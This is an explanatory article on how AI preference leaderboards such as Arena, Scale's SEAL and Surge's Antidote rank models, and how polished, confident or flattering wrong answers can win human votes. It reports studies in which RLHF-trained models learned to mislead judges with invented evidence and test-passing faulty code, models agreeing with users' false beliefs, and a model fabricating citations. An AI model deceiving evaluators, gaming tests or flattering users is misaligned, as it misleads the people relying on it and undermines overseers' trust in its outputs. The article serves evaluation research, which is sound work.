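# Leaderboard designs meant to stop pleasing but wrong answers from winning

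## How voting ranks models and how a wrong answer can win

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by the choices people make between pairs of their answers. The largest is Arena, which researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It has since become a company, called LMArena until January 2026. On its site, anyone can put a question to two AI models at once and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their method, reports around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in the first nine months. AI companies cite the ranking when they advertise their models.

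An exam needs an answer key, meaning a stored correct answer or a test program, and much of what people ask a chatbot (a cover letter, a travel plan, advice about a quarrel) has none. Fixed exam questions also leak into the text on which developers train their models. Voting avoids both problems, but a vote records which answer a person liked better, and people sometimes like a wrong answer because it is long, confident, neatly laid out or flattering. Companies and researchers have tried several designs to keep such answers from winning, including expert voters, harder prompts, voters who can run the program or see the sources, answer keys, and logs of what a model did. Judging these designs requires knowing how votes become a ranking and where that process can reward a wrong answer.

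### From one vote to a rating

In a blind pairwise vote, a visitor writes a prompt, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions if the first answers do not settle the matter, then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names already visible do not count toward the ranking.

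Because Arena hides the models' names, voters cannot knowingly favour a company they admire. Arena also discards conversations in which the name of a model or its maker comes up. Hiding the names does not change how persuasive the answers are.

The Bradley-Terry model, the statistical method that turns these votes into a list, gives every AI model a single score. Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1929, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

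P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Arena's software finds the ratings under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Only differences matter, since adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. The 400 is a convention from chess, and it means that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Turned around, the formula converts a win rate p into a lead:

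lead in rating points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A model that wins 60% of its votes against another scores about 70 points higher. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Arena counted each tie as half a win for both models, and proposes a finer treatment. Arena has also released its ranking code, under its older name LMArena, so outsiders can recompute a ranking from the votes it publishes.

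The ranking doesn't account for why people vote, so a vote from someone who checked both answers against a textbook counts as much as a vote from someone who liked the bullet points.

Arena's main correction for this is style control. It adds terms to the rating formula for how much the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. It estimates from the votes how much each of these helps an answer win, and gives each model a rating with that effect removed. Style control does not check whether either answer is true.

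The same method can correct for other voter biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 describes two more corrections, both for votes that Arena collects by turning some ordinary chats into battles. One corrects for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same maker wrote the earlier replies in the chat.

### The arithmetic of a wrong answer that wins

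A small calculation makes the problem concrete. It is an illustration and comes from no published study.

Take one factual question and two answers. One answer is right and plain. The other is wrong and polished: longer, better laid out, surer of itself or more agreeable. The voter notices the error with probability c, the detection rate, and a voter who notices it votes for the right answer. A voter who does not notice sees two answers that look equally true and goes by everything else. Such a voter picks the polished one with probability s, the polish advantage. For the wrong answer to win, the voter has to miss the error and then prefer the polish:

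P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − c) × s

Suppose a polished but wrong answer gets 70% of the votes from people who don't notice the error and none from those who do. If one voter in five notices, it gets 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of all votes and leads by about 42 rating points. If three in five notice, it gets 28% and trails by about 164. The two answers tie when the share of voters who notice is 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the wrong answer's share of the vote among those who don't notice. For s = 0.7, that is about 0.29.

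| Detection rate (c) | Polish advantage (s) | Wrong answer wins | Its lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 56% | +42 |
| 0.29 | 0.7 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 28% | −164 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% | −70 |

The last row shows roughly what an ideal style control would achieve. It cancels the effect of polish completely (s = 0.5) but leaves voters as inattentive as before, and the right answer leads by 70 points. Tripling the detection rate without changing the effect of polish gives the right answer a lead more than twice as large.

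But a leaderboard pools votes over all prompts, and on many of them both answers will be right. Suppose the polished model errs on one prompt in ten and the plain model never errs. On the other nine prompts, the polished model wins 70% of votes on polish alone. With c = 0.2, it wins about 69% of all votes and leads by 136 points. If voters caught every error, its lead would shrink by about 43 points to 92, but it would still win 63% of votes and rank above the more accurate model.

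For the nine prompts, this is arguably not a defect, because someone who gets two correct answers can reasonably prefer the friendlier one. But a single score combines this preference with accuracy, and readers tend to treat the score as a measure of overall quality.

The calculation leaves out voters who wrongly see an error in the right answer and voters who notice a mistake but forgive it. It also assumes that c and s are independent, which they probably are not, because the polish that makes an answer attractive may also make its errors harder to see.

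### When the author of the prompt is also the judge

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a special case that voting handles badly, because on Arena the person who votes also wrote the prompt. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure flu and asks which one to request from the doctor. One answer names an antibiotic, and the other explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses. To this voter, the first answer looks correct and the second looks like a mistake or a lecture. The detection rate c is close to zero because the voter already believes the error. At c = 0, the wrong answer wins with probability s, which at 0.7 means a lead of about 147 points. The lead could be larger if the voter counts the correction as an error.

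There is still a good argument for letting the prompt's author judge the answers, because only the author knows what the request was for, whether the tone suits the recipient, or whether a recipe fits what is in the kitchen. Arena has moved further in this direction with its video leaderboard, which used to count votes from other members of a Discord community who could see the prompt and the results. Since March 2026, only the prompt's author can vote.

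In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), one version of an assistant was instructed to agree with whatever the user stated, look for reasons why the user might be right, back down under any pushback and never tell the user they were wrong. Ordinary models do some of this without instructions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a simple statement of opinion ("I believe the answer is X") led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In another experiment, on medical and mathematical questions, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

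People also seem to like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical scenarios and one with live conversations. Participants in both rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the others. That figure compares average ratings under two conditions, so it does not convert into leaderboard rating points. A vote between two visible answers could well come out differently, since an answer that contradicts users at least gives them a reason to ask who is right.

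Liu (2026), however, found no significant effect of sycophancy on Arena votes (p = 0.72). The study took a public set of 140,000 votes, kept about 98,000 of them, and tried to predict the winners from eleven surface features of the text, including a sycophancy score. The result counts against the idea that flattering phrases win votes on Arena. It is much weaker evidence about agreement with a user's mistake, because that depends on what the user believed, and Liu's features took no account of what the text meant. Whether this kind of agreement affects Arena votes, and by how much, remains open.

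### How often voters miss the error

Two groups have gone back over Arena votes, and their results are far apart.

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge them again without knowing which model was which. The students checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases. They agreed with each other in 79% to 90%, so a good part of the disagreement comes from taste or from prompts that have no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap of 5 to 10 percentage points between the two rates mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

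Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, while the two checkers preferred it in 89% and 87%. This gives GPT-4-Turbo a lead of about 254 rating points based on the voters' preferences, and between 329 and 370 based on the checkers'. The voters therefore ranked the two models in the right order but understated the gap. A similar distortion could change the order of two models that are closer in accuracy. The sample is small, and the people who ran the check also ran the leaderboard.

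Surge AI reported a much worse result in an undated post. It analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The post gives two clear examples of voters missing an error. In one, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

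The 52% is harder to accept. Surge does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who re-read them or how it handled ties. Its heading over the figure is "52% Wrong", but disagreeing with a vote does not show that the winning answer was wrong. The rate also seems too high. Two people who each toss a coin to choose between two answers will disagree half the time, so at 52% Arena's votes would carry no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley students' 73% to 83% agreement. Perhaps Surge picked contested votes, or prompts where errors are easy to miss.

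Surge also has a commercial interest, since it sells human evaluation and later launched a leaderboard that competes with Arena's. It offers no data for its claim that voters skim for two seconds. Its claim that Arena has "no quality control" may have been true when it wrote the post, but Arena added a filter in September 2025, according to its changelog, that removes users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The filter targets people who click arbitrarily, so it doesn't remove conscientious voters who believe a false answer.

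Neither re-reading gives a clean value for the detection rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, because the researchers knew the answers to the questions they used. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people approve of, or that a program trained on their preferences scores highly. In one test, the reward came from a program trained on Arena votes.

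Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged whether answers about long passages were right. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer, could consult the source text, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

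After the model was trained on the Arena-based reward, the judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, though the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, where the reward was for passing the two simplest test cases, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judges rejected, therefore fell from 53% to 30% for questions and from 70% to 52% for programs. With the detection rates for questions in the illustration above, and s still at 0.7, a wrong answer goes from winning 33% of votes to winning 49%, almost exactly the break-even point.

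On the questions, the judges used the full three minutes both times, so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained model invented plausible evidence and argued for a wrong choice without contradicting itself, while the untrained model often began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs also passed the few tests that the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

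These numbers do not transfer directly to Arena. The judges saw one answer at a time, and seeing a rival answer beside it might have alerted them to errors. On a question with two options, a judge who guesses rejects half the wrong answers without noticing an error, so the rejection rate overstates detection. Arena voters, however, earn nothing for being right, and Wen and colleagues suppose that such voters often spend about a minute. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023. The direction of the change is more useful, because it shows that a developer who trains toward votes can lower the detection rate without meaning to.

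Assertive wording helps explain how a wrong answer can win. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. As a benchmark, the three researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors throughout, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68.

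So confidence helps a wrong answer in two ways, by raising s and by lowering c, and a calculation that holds c fixed understates the benefit. The correlation alone would not settle this, because good answers may sound more confident and the benchmark came from the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. In a separate test on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and a factual error lowered it far less.

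Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that voters became stricter. Across fourteen pairs of models that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for the same voters over time as well as for newcomers. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. If the stricter voters had been catching errors that they used to miss, that share would probably have risen.

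### How much polish is worth

Most estimates of how much style affects votes come from Arena's own data. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control in *Does style matter?*. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The method compares lengths proportionally, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

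LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. A model that reasons step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so style control would take away credit the model had earned.

Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, using another AI model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 100 points, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped. Arena described it as customised to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Like LMSYS, Arena warns that cheerful answers may also be better ones.

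Liu's independent analysis used eleven style features, which ignore what the text says. They ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because better models might write longer answers, he repeated the test on pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. The style features still scored 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on which two models were competing. In these close matches, length mattered much less, and paragraphing and bullet points became the main predictors. The effect is modest, and Liu notes that about 96% of the variation in votes comes from other sources.

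None of these figures measures the polish advantage exactly, because nobody separated the votes in which the voter had spotted an error from the rest. They do suggest that 0.7 is somewhat high for tone or formatting alone. At s = 0.64, the break-even detection rate falls to about 0.22, so the right answer wins if more than about 22% of voters notice the mistake. Wen's judges would exceed that rate even after the training that misled them. The most worrying prompts are therefore those where hardly anyone notices the mistake, and the clearest example is a question based on the voter's own false belief.

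### Where a design can intervene

A leaderboard designer can change who judges the answers. An expert should notice more errors than a casual voter, and a judge who did not write the prompt has no belief of their own to defend. But an outside judge has to guess what the prompt's author wanted.

The choice of prompts matters because nine in ten questions were easy, and on those the polished model won 70% of the votes and accuracy made no difference. Harder prompts raise the share of votes in which one answer is right and the other wrong. They also make errors harder to see, so they may require better judges.

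A third thing a leaderboard can change is what voters can see. It can let them run a program instead of reading its code, or open the sources behind a claim. This helps only to the extent that voters use what they are given. The students in Wen's experiment could run every program, but after the model was trained they still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones.

Finally, someone can check answers for correctness separately from the vote. An answer key in effect sets the detection rate to 1, even when voters are tired or flattered. A correctness gate, a rule that a wrong answer cannot beat a right one, then leaves voters to choose only between two right answers or two wrong ones. This works only for questions that have a key, and many questions people bring to a chatbot have none.

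## Expert raters: Scale's SEAL leaderboards and Surge's Antidote

A leaderboard can hire experts who should catch errors that casual voters may miss. Scale AI did this in May 2024 with its SEAL leaderboards, and Surge AI did it in 2026 with Antidote. Both companies sell human-made data or evaluation to AI developers, so they had access to specialists, but they also rank the kind of companies that buy from them. Both promise that experts will notice errors that visitors to Arena overlook, which would raise the detection rate, c. Surge also claims that experts are harder to charm, which would lower the polish advantage, s.

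### How SEAL worked in 2024

Scale founded its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023. On 29 May 2024, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* announced the lab's first four leaderboards, for coding, Spanish, instruction following and mathematics. The first three relied on human judges, while the mathematics board only checked whether answers to school-level problems were right.

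For the coding board, Scale recruited prompt writers with experience in programming or data science. It barred them from copying questions or code from public sites such as Stack Overflow and GitHub, in case that material was in a model's training data. According to *Coding*, Scale Labs' own account of the method, they wrote about 2,500 prompts, reviewers kept 1,500 of them, and 1,000 remained after a final audit.

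One sample prompt asks for a program that predicts how long a robot vacuum will take to clean a room. A 20-square-metre room takes 30 minutes, each further square metre adds two minutes, and each percentage point missing from the battery adds 0.5% to the time. A 50-square-metre room with a 75% battery therefore takes 90 minutes plus 12.5%, or about 101 minutes. Someone who didn't write the prompt can check this answer because the prompt contains everything needed to judge it, but many of the prompts people give chatbots don't.

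Scale vetted the raters through interviews and tests in their subject, including "golden tasks" for which it already knew the right answer. A rater then saw two answers to the same prompt and marked each one yes or no on four points: whether it followed the prompt, whether it was correct, whether the code ran efficiently, and whether it was readable and well documented. Next, the rater compared the two answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and explained the comparison and every "no". Scale asked raters to run any substantial code. They could leave correctness unmarked when a program needed files or a larger system that the prompt did not supply.

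Three people rated each pair separately. Reviewers went over their ratings in two rounds, and auditors rechecked a random 10%.

The Spanish board used a longer form, with 16 criteria according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Several of them target qualities that help a wrong answer win on Arena. Scale Labs' *Spanish* lists separate marks for false claims, for opinions or unverifiable claims presented as facts, and for wordiness. Scale also told raters to mark instruction following and accuracy separately, because an answer can follow the instructions perfectly and still be inaccurate. This should reduce how much a good impression affects the judgement of accuracy, but it may not remove the effect. Hosking's crowdworkers also marked errors by type, and they still missed more of them in assertive answers.

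Scale paired every model with every other model at least 50 times, each time on a prompt drawn at random from the 1,000, according to the 2024 version of its coding page. It then converted the comparisons into wins, losses and ties and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them, following Arena's method, according to Scale AI's *Methodology*. The conversion discarded the strength of each preference, so a strong preference counted the same as a slight one. To get margins of error, Scale redrew its data at random many times and recomputed the ratings each time. On the later version of the board, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose margins put them clearly ahead of it.

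That ranking method can give models with different scores the same rank. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) listed GPT-4 Turbo Preview at 1155 on coding, GPT-4o at 1144 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1112, all tied for first.

Scale also had a rule that it would normally test a model only if its developer had not yet seen the prompts, because every test sends them through the developer's servers, where the developer could log them and train on them. Scale allowed exceptions for major launches and greyed out the affected models on the board. It made exceptions almost at once for GPT-4o and the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it tested 29 days after earlier models from the same companies. Scale argued that the gap was too short for the developers to exploit.

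The rule is hard to follow on a leaderboard that has to keep up with a few companies releasing models every few months. The last version of the coding board lists seven Google models, from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Scale still described its test set as 1,000 prompts. Unless Scale changed the prompts, the exception had become normal practice. The rule also protects only against developers who train on the questions, not against raters who favor answers with bullet points.

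### How much correctness counted in a SEAL rating

Scale ranked the models by the overall comparison alone. The yes/no marks were meant to make raters think about correctness before they chose, but a rater could still prefer an answer they had marked incorrect.

Scale's published error rates allow a rough check on how much correctness weighed. In 2024 its raters found correctness errors in 35% of answers from the April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and in 25% from the May version. Suppose that raters always chose the correct answer when only one was correct, and otherwise split evenly. The newer version would then win half of its comparisons plus half the difference between the error rates:

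0.50 + (0.35 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.55

This corresponds to a lead of 35 rating points, but the May version led by 103 (994 to 891) on the last version of the coding board. The same calculation for two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus (27% errors) and Claude 3 Sonnet (36%), predicts a lead of 31 points for Opus, but its actual lead was 80.

Correctness marks alone therefore account for well under half of either lead. This estimate is rough, because the ratings come from comparisons with all the other models and are from a later date than the error rates, but both leads exceed the prediction by more than the published margins of error. The rest of each lead is not necessarily due to polish. Raters also had to consider efficiency and whether the answer followed the prompt, and a program that fails in one rare case is better than one that won't start, even though both get a "no" for correctness.

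Style could affect judgements of readability, and Scale reported that readability and correctness were the two main sources of error across models. Readability is partly a matter of substance in code, since someone has to maintain the program. The raters' written reasons address both style and substance. In one published case, a user supplied a database query that assigned students to training courses and asked for sample data to test it. The user's description gave no minimum grade for the leadership course, but the query required 3.6. GPT-4o stated that a student with 3.5 qualified. The rater caught this, and also faulted GPT-4o for repeating the user's code. In another, a rater preferred a web page from the newer Gemini model because the older model's page did not resize properly, but also praised the winner's clear explanations and "polished visual appearance".

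Scale's experts also had more errors to catch than in the earlier illustration, where the polished model erred on one prompt in ten. If two models with error rates of 25% and 35% make their errors independently, exactly one of the two answers is wrong in about 42% of comparisons. Errors probably cluster on the hard prompts, which would lower that share, but there would still be many comparisons in which better error detection could affect the ranking.

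### What SEAL is now

Very little of this design remains. Scale marked the coding and Spanish boards as deprecated as of March 2025. In *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, Bing Liu (2025), the lab's head of research, based five of the six awards on benchmark boards and the sixth, for the public's favourite, on SEAL Showdown, where ordinary users vote. In March 2026 Scale began presenting the lab's work under the name Scale Labs, as Liu (2026) announced in *Introducing Scale Labs*.

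Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed 19 boards on 22 October 2026. All 19 show benchmark scores, for tasks such as restructuring software, legal reasoning and crisis support, and none shows an Elo-type rating computed from side-by-side human comparisons. People may still mark some of the answers, because a benchmark score can be based on human marks and the list does not give the marker for each board. But Scale says that people generally design the tests and set the criteria, while language models do the marking at scale.

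In 2024 Scale AI's *Leaderboards* still promised evaluations "performed by thoroughly vetted experts". Experts now mostly work earlier in the process, writing the questions and marking rules, so they no longer have to judge every comparison. Scale Labs' *Blog*, for example, describes DistressBench, the company's test of crisis support, as written by clinicians. Experts who write marking rules before seeing any answers can't be swayed by how an answer looks, but their rules can only cover faults they thought of.

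### Antidote

Surge AI launched Antidote in 2026. The launch post is undated, but it places the Llama 4 affair of 2025 in "last year" and was online by 26 May. The first edition covers everyday use, and Surge planned to add editions for medicine, law, engineering and work done by AI agents.

According to Surge, the raters are specialists such as doctors, lawyers and senior engineers, each working in their own field. The prompt comes from the rater's own history, for example a bug they were stuck on or a research question they needed answered. They sent it weeks earlier, so they often know how the matter turned out. The rater reads both answers in full, opens the citations and runs the code, and may spend hours on a single response. Surge wants the rater to judge which answer they would still be glad of a month later.

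Surge gives much less detail than Scale. It does not explain how it vets the specialists, how it pairs models, whether it hides the models' names or what form the rater fills in. Scale published its criteria, so an outsider can at least see that a wrong program got a "no" on some criterion. Surge names four principles (in plain words, substance, real stakes, taste and honesty) but does not explain how a rater should weigh them against each other. Taste is an odd choice for a leaderboard meant to resist surface appeal. Surge argues that most real problems have better and worse answers but no single right one, which is fair for an apology or an essay.

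In its best example, someone asked how to repair their dopamine receptors, the structures through which brain cells respond to the chemical dopamine. One model wrote an essay with numbered sections, bold subheadings, a citation to the medical database PubMed after every claim, and a table that ranked the treatments by strength of evidence. The raters, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience, opened the citations and found real PubMed pages for papers that had nothing to do with the claims. Surge adds that some of the recommended treatments would have made the problem worse. The other model distinguished what researchers know from what they suspect, and showed which evidence came from rodents and which from humans.

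This answer would be dangerous on Arena because its errors look like rigour. Twenty citations give a voter a reason to trust the answer and therefore less reason to check it, which raises s and lowers c. A quick check of the links would not reveal the errors, because the links work.

The example shows the value of careful reading more than the value of expertise. Anyone who opened the links and read the titles could have seen within a few minutes that the papers were about something else. Expertise matters for the more serious point, that the treatments would do harm, because an unrelated citation shows only that a claim lacks support. In Surge's other example, a user asked for kayak-friendly towns near Latham, in upstate New York, and a rater who lives in the area found that most of the recommended restaurants did not exist. Local knowledge helped, but a rater without it could have found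 the same problem by checking a map.

The dopamine case also fits poorly with Surge's description of its method. If every prompt comes from the rater's own history, the person with the dopamine question should also be the specialist who judged the answers. But Surge describes a real user with a problem to fix and several expert raters. Perhaps some prompts come from other people, or the post's account is simplified.

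Surge picked these cases to advertise its leaderboard. They show that its raters can catch a well-disguised error, but not how often they do.

### Who wrote the question and who judges it

SEAL and Antidote deal differently with voters who grade answers to their own questions. On SEAL, three raters judged answers to a prompt drawn at random from a common pool, so its author had no special say. This keeps the author's false beliefs from affecting the vote unless specialists share them. Scale reduced the guesswork about what the author wanted by using prompts that state their requirements in full, such as the robot vacuum prompt. Requests that depend on private circumstances are hard to write that way, so they are left out.

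In Antidote, the author is still the judge but judges after some time has passed, so the judgment can draw on things only the author knows. In Surge's example, a rater submits an essay draft that took 15 minutes to write, and a model calls it a masterpiece. The rater knows how little work went into the draft and marks the model down for sycophancy. An outside judge might think the draft was decent and the praise merely generous.

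Waiting to rate a response helps when the correct answer has since become clear. A programmer who asked a chatbot about a bug three weeks ago now knows what caused it, and will recognise a wrong diagnosis even if it is well written.

But many outcomes are less clear. The person in the earlier example who believes that antibiotics cure flu may take them, recover after a week as most people do, and return more convinced. Antidote has to rely on its raters' expertise here, since a doctor would not start with that belief. Specialists have mistaken beliefs too, particularly about their own past decisions. A lawyer who settled a case on certain terms may prefer the answer that recommends those terms. Knowing the outcome can also distort a rater's judgement. An answer that ranked the true cause second of three may have been the best possible advice at the time, but look worse in hindsight than a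 lucky guess.

The requirement also changes the mix of prompts, favouring questions that led to something useful and questions that the rater remembers. This probably makes errors easier to detect, but it means that Antidote's results are less informative about vague or open-ended requests.

### Do experts resist style?

Surge asserts that a model "can't sweet-talk its way past a cardiologist who's actually reading", but its launch post reports no direct test of this. Such a test would give specialists answers with known errors, half of them plainly written and half polished, and count the errors they miss. Scale came closer, because it selected raters using golden tasks with known answers, and the rate at which raters passed these tasks is almost a detection rate. Scale's account of its method does not include that rate.

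Neither company's published method reports agreement between raters or how much answer length affected the experts' choices, though Scale had three ratings of every pair and could have calculated agreement. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, Scale adjusts for length, formatting and loading time on SEAL Showdown, but its account of the expert ratings mentions no such correction. Scale may have assumed that experts do not need one.

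The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and it is not very reassuring. Programming students had ten minutes per program and could run the code, but they rejected only 52% of the trained model's faulty programs. A senior engineer with an hour and a known outcome would presumably do better, and Surge's claim depends on how much better.

Scale doesn't explain how it settled disagreements among its three raters, so using three could have helped a lot or hardly at all. If the 52% is each rater's chance of noticing an error, and the raters notice independently, a majority vote would catch an error 53% of the time. If one written objection is enough to make the reviewers look again, the rate rises to 89%, because an error gets through only when all three raters miss it. Scale required written reasons and had two rounds of review, so something near the higher figure is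 possible. But assuming independence is optimistic, because an error disguised well enough to fool one engineer will often fool the next.

As for the number of judgements, Scale published a minimum. Thirteen models with at least 50 comparisons per pair make at least 3,900 comparisons, or 600 for each model. Surge publishes 95% intervals but no counts. The intervals nevertheless give a rough idea. For a model that meets well-matched opponents n times, the usual margin of error is about

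681 / √n rating points

With n = 600, the formula gives a margin of 28 points. Scale's published margins ran from 22 to 35, so the formula seems to work. In a copy of Surge AI's *Benchmarks* from 18 November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a margin of about 10 points, which implies around 4,600 comparisons. Claude Fable 5's margin of about 13.5 points implies around 2,500. The total for all 47 models on the board is roughly 65,000 comparisons.

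If each took an expert half an hour, that would be more than 30,000 hours of work in under a year. That is possible for a company whose business is hiring raters, but it suggests that responses that take hours are rare, unless Surge computes its intervals in some other way or counts several judgements per comparison.

### Antidote's ranking beside Arena's

If experts notice errors that visitors miss, their rankings should differ from Arena's. The two scales have different zero points, so the table below gives each model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, a model that appears in all the lists. Arena published the scores for Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 3 12B in a list of the best text models at each price, dated 20 September 2026. The Arena scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 Beta are from earlier in the year, as reproduced by AI Info Trend, in *Which AI Model Reigns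 Supreme in 2026?*

| Model | Lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Arena (text) | Lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Antidote (18 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8 | +49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −12 | +45 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | −5 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not in Arena's price list | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | −9 | −41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −163 | −149 |

Arena and Antidote both place Gemma 3 12B, a small model, far behind, but they agree much less about the stronger models. Those that Arena has scored are within 13 points of each other, which is close to a tie. The same models span 98 points on Antidote. Arena's visitors hardly distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from Grok 4.20 Beta, while Surge's experts would choose Gemini in about 63% of votes. Antidote's margins of error are too small for chance to explain gaps this large.

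Experts who notice more errors would produce this pattern, because careful judging favors models that make fewer errors. But several other differences could also produce it. Specialists' old work problems may separate models better than the prompts visitors type into Arena. The model settings may differ too. Arena tested Muse Spark 1.2 with a very high reasoning setting, for instance, while Surge lists no setting for its Antidote entries. Arena corrects its ratings for style and Surge describes no such correction, so polish may influence Antidote's ratings more. The Arena scores are also older than Surge's by about two months or more, although ratings based on thousands of votes usually move by only a few points.

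Even if the prompts and settings matched perfectly, the votes would show only that the two groups disagree. Deciding which group is right requires a separate measure of accuracy.

Surge's other leaderboards give mixed hints about whether Antidote mainly rewards accuracy. On Hemingway-bench, professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing for taste, originality, coherence and emotional intelligence. Its top eight models are all in Antidote's top nine, and Claude Fable 5 leads both. If Antidote mainly rewarded accuracy, one would expect the two rankings to differ more. Strong models may simply be good at both, or Antidote's specialists may, like other readers, prefer well-written answers.

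Llama 4 Maverick ranks second to last on Hemingway-bench, with 803 points. A version of the model had placed second on Arena, by Surge's account, but Meta had tuned that version specially for Arena. Surge's list does not show which version its writers judged, so the difference in rank may not be evidence that expert judges do better than Arena's voters.

Surge also scores models on professional tasks, and they rank very differently there than on Antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, second on Antidote, scored 0.4% on the healthcare tasks and 0.3% on the finance tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, 18th on Antidote, scored 4.4% and 11.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about twice as high as Claude Fable 5 in finance and nearly three times as high in healthcare, yet it trails the older model by 34 points on Antidote. The professional tasks are long and require finding and using files, so a model could do badly on them and still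 answer everyday questions well. A high rank on Antidote is therefore poor evidence that a model can be trusted with professional work, even though Antidote's judges were professionals.

Antidote is also slow to include new models. In the November copy, it had no ratings for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which Arena had added to its text ranking in September. Surge had already tested all three on its marked professional tasks.

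## Ranking models on hard and expert prompts only

Scale and Surge choose their judges, but Arena lets anyone vote, so it has tried choosing the prompts instead. It computes a separate ranking from the existing votes on difficult prompts, which requires no new judging. Arena launched one such ranking, Hard Prompts, in May 2024, and a stricter one, Arena Expert, in November 2025.

### How Arena decides that a prompt is hard

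Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Hard Prompts*, had a language model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, label more than a million Arena prompts against seven criteria. Li, Chiang and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena Categories*, define the criteria roughly like this:

- Specificity: the request is well defined and unambiguous.
- Domain knowledge: it tests knowledge of a particular field.
- Complexity: it has several steps of reasoning, components or variables.
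- Problem-solving: the model has to analyse a problem and work out a solution.
- Creativity: the approach takes some invention.
- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be precise and correct.
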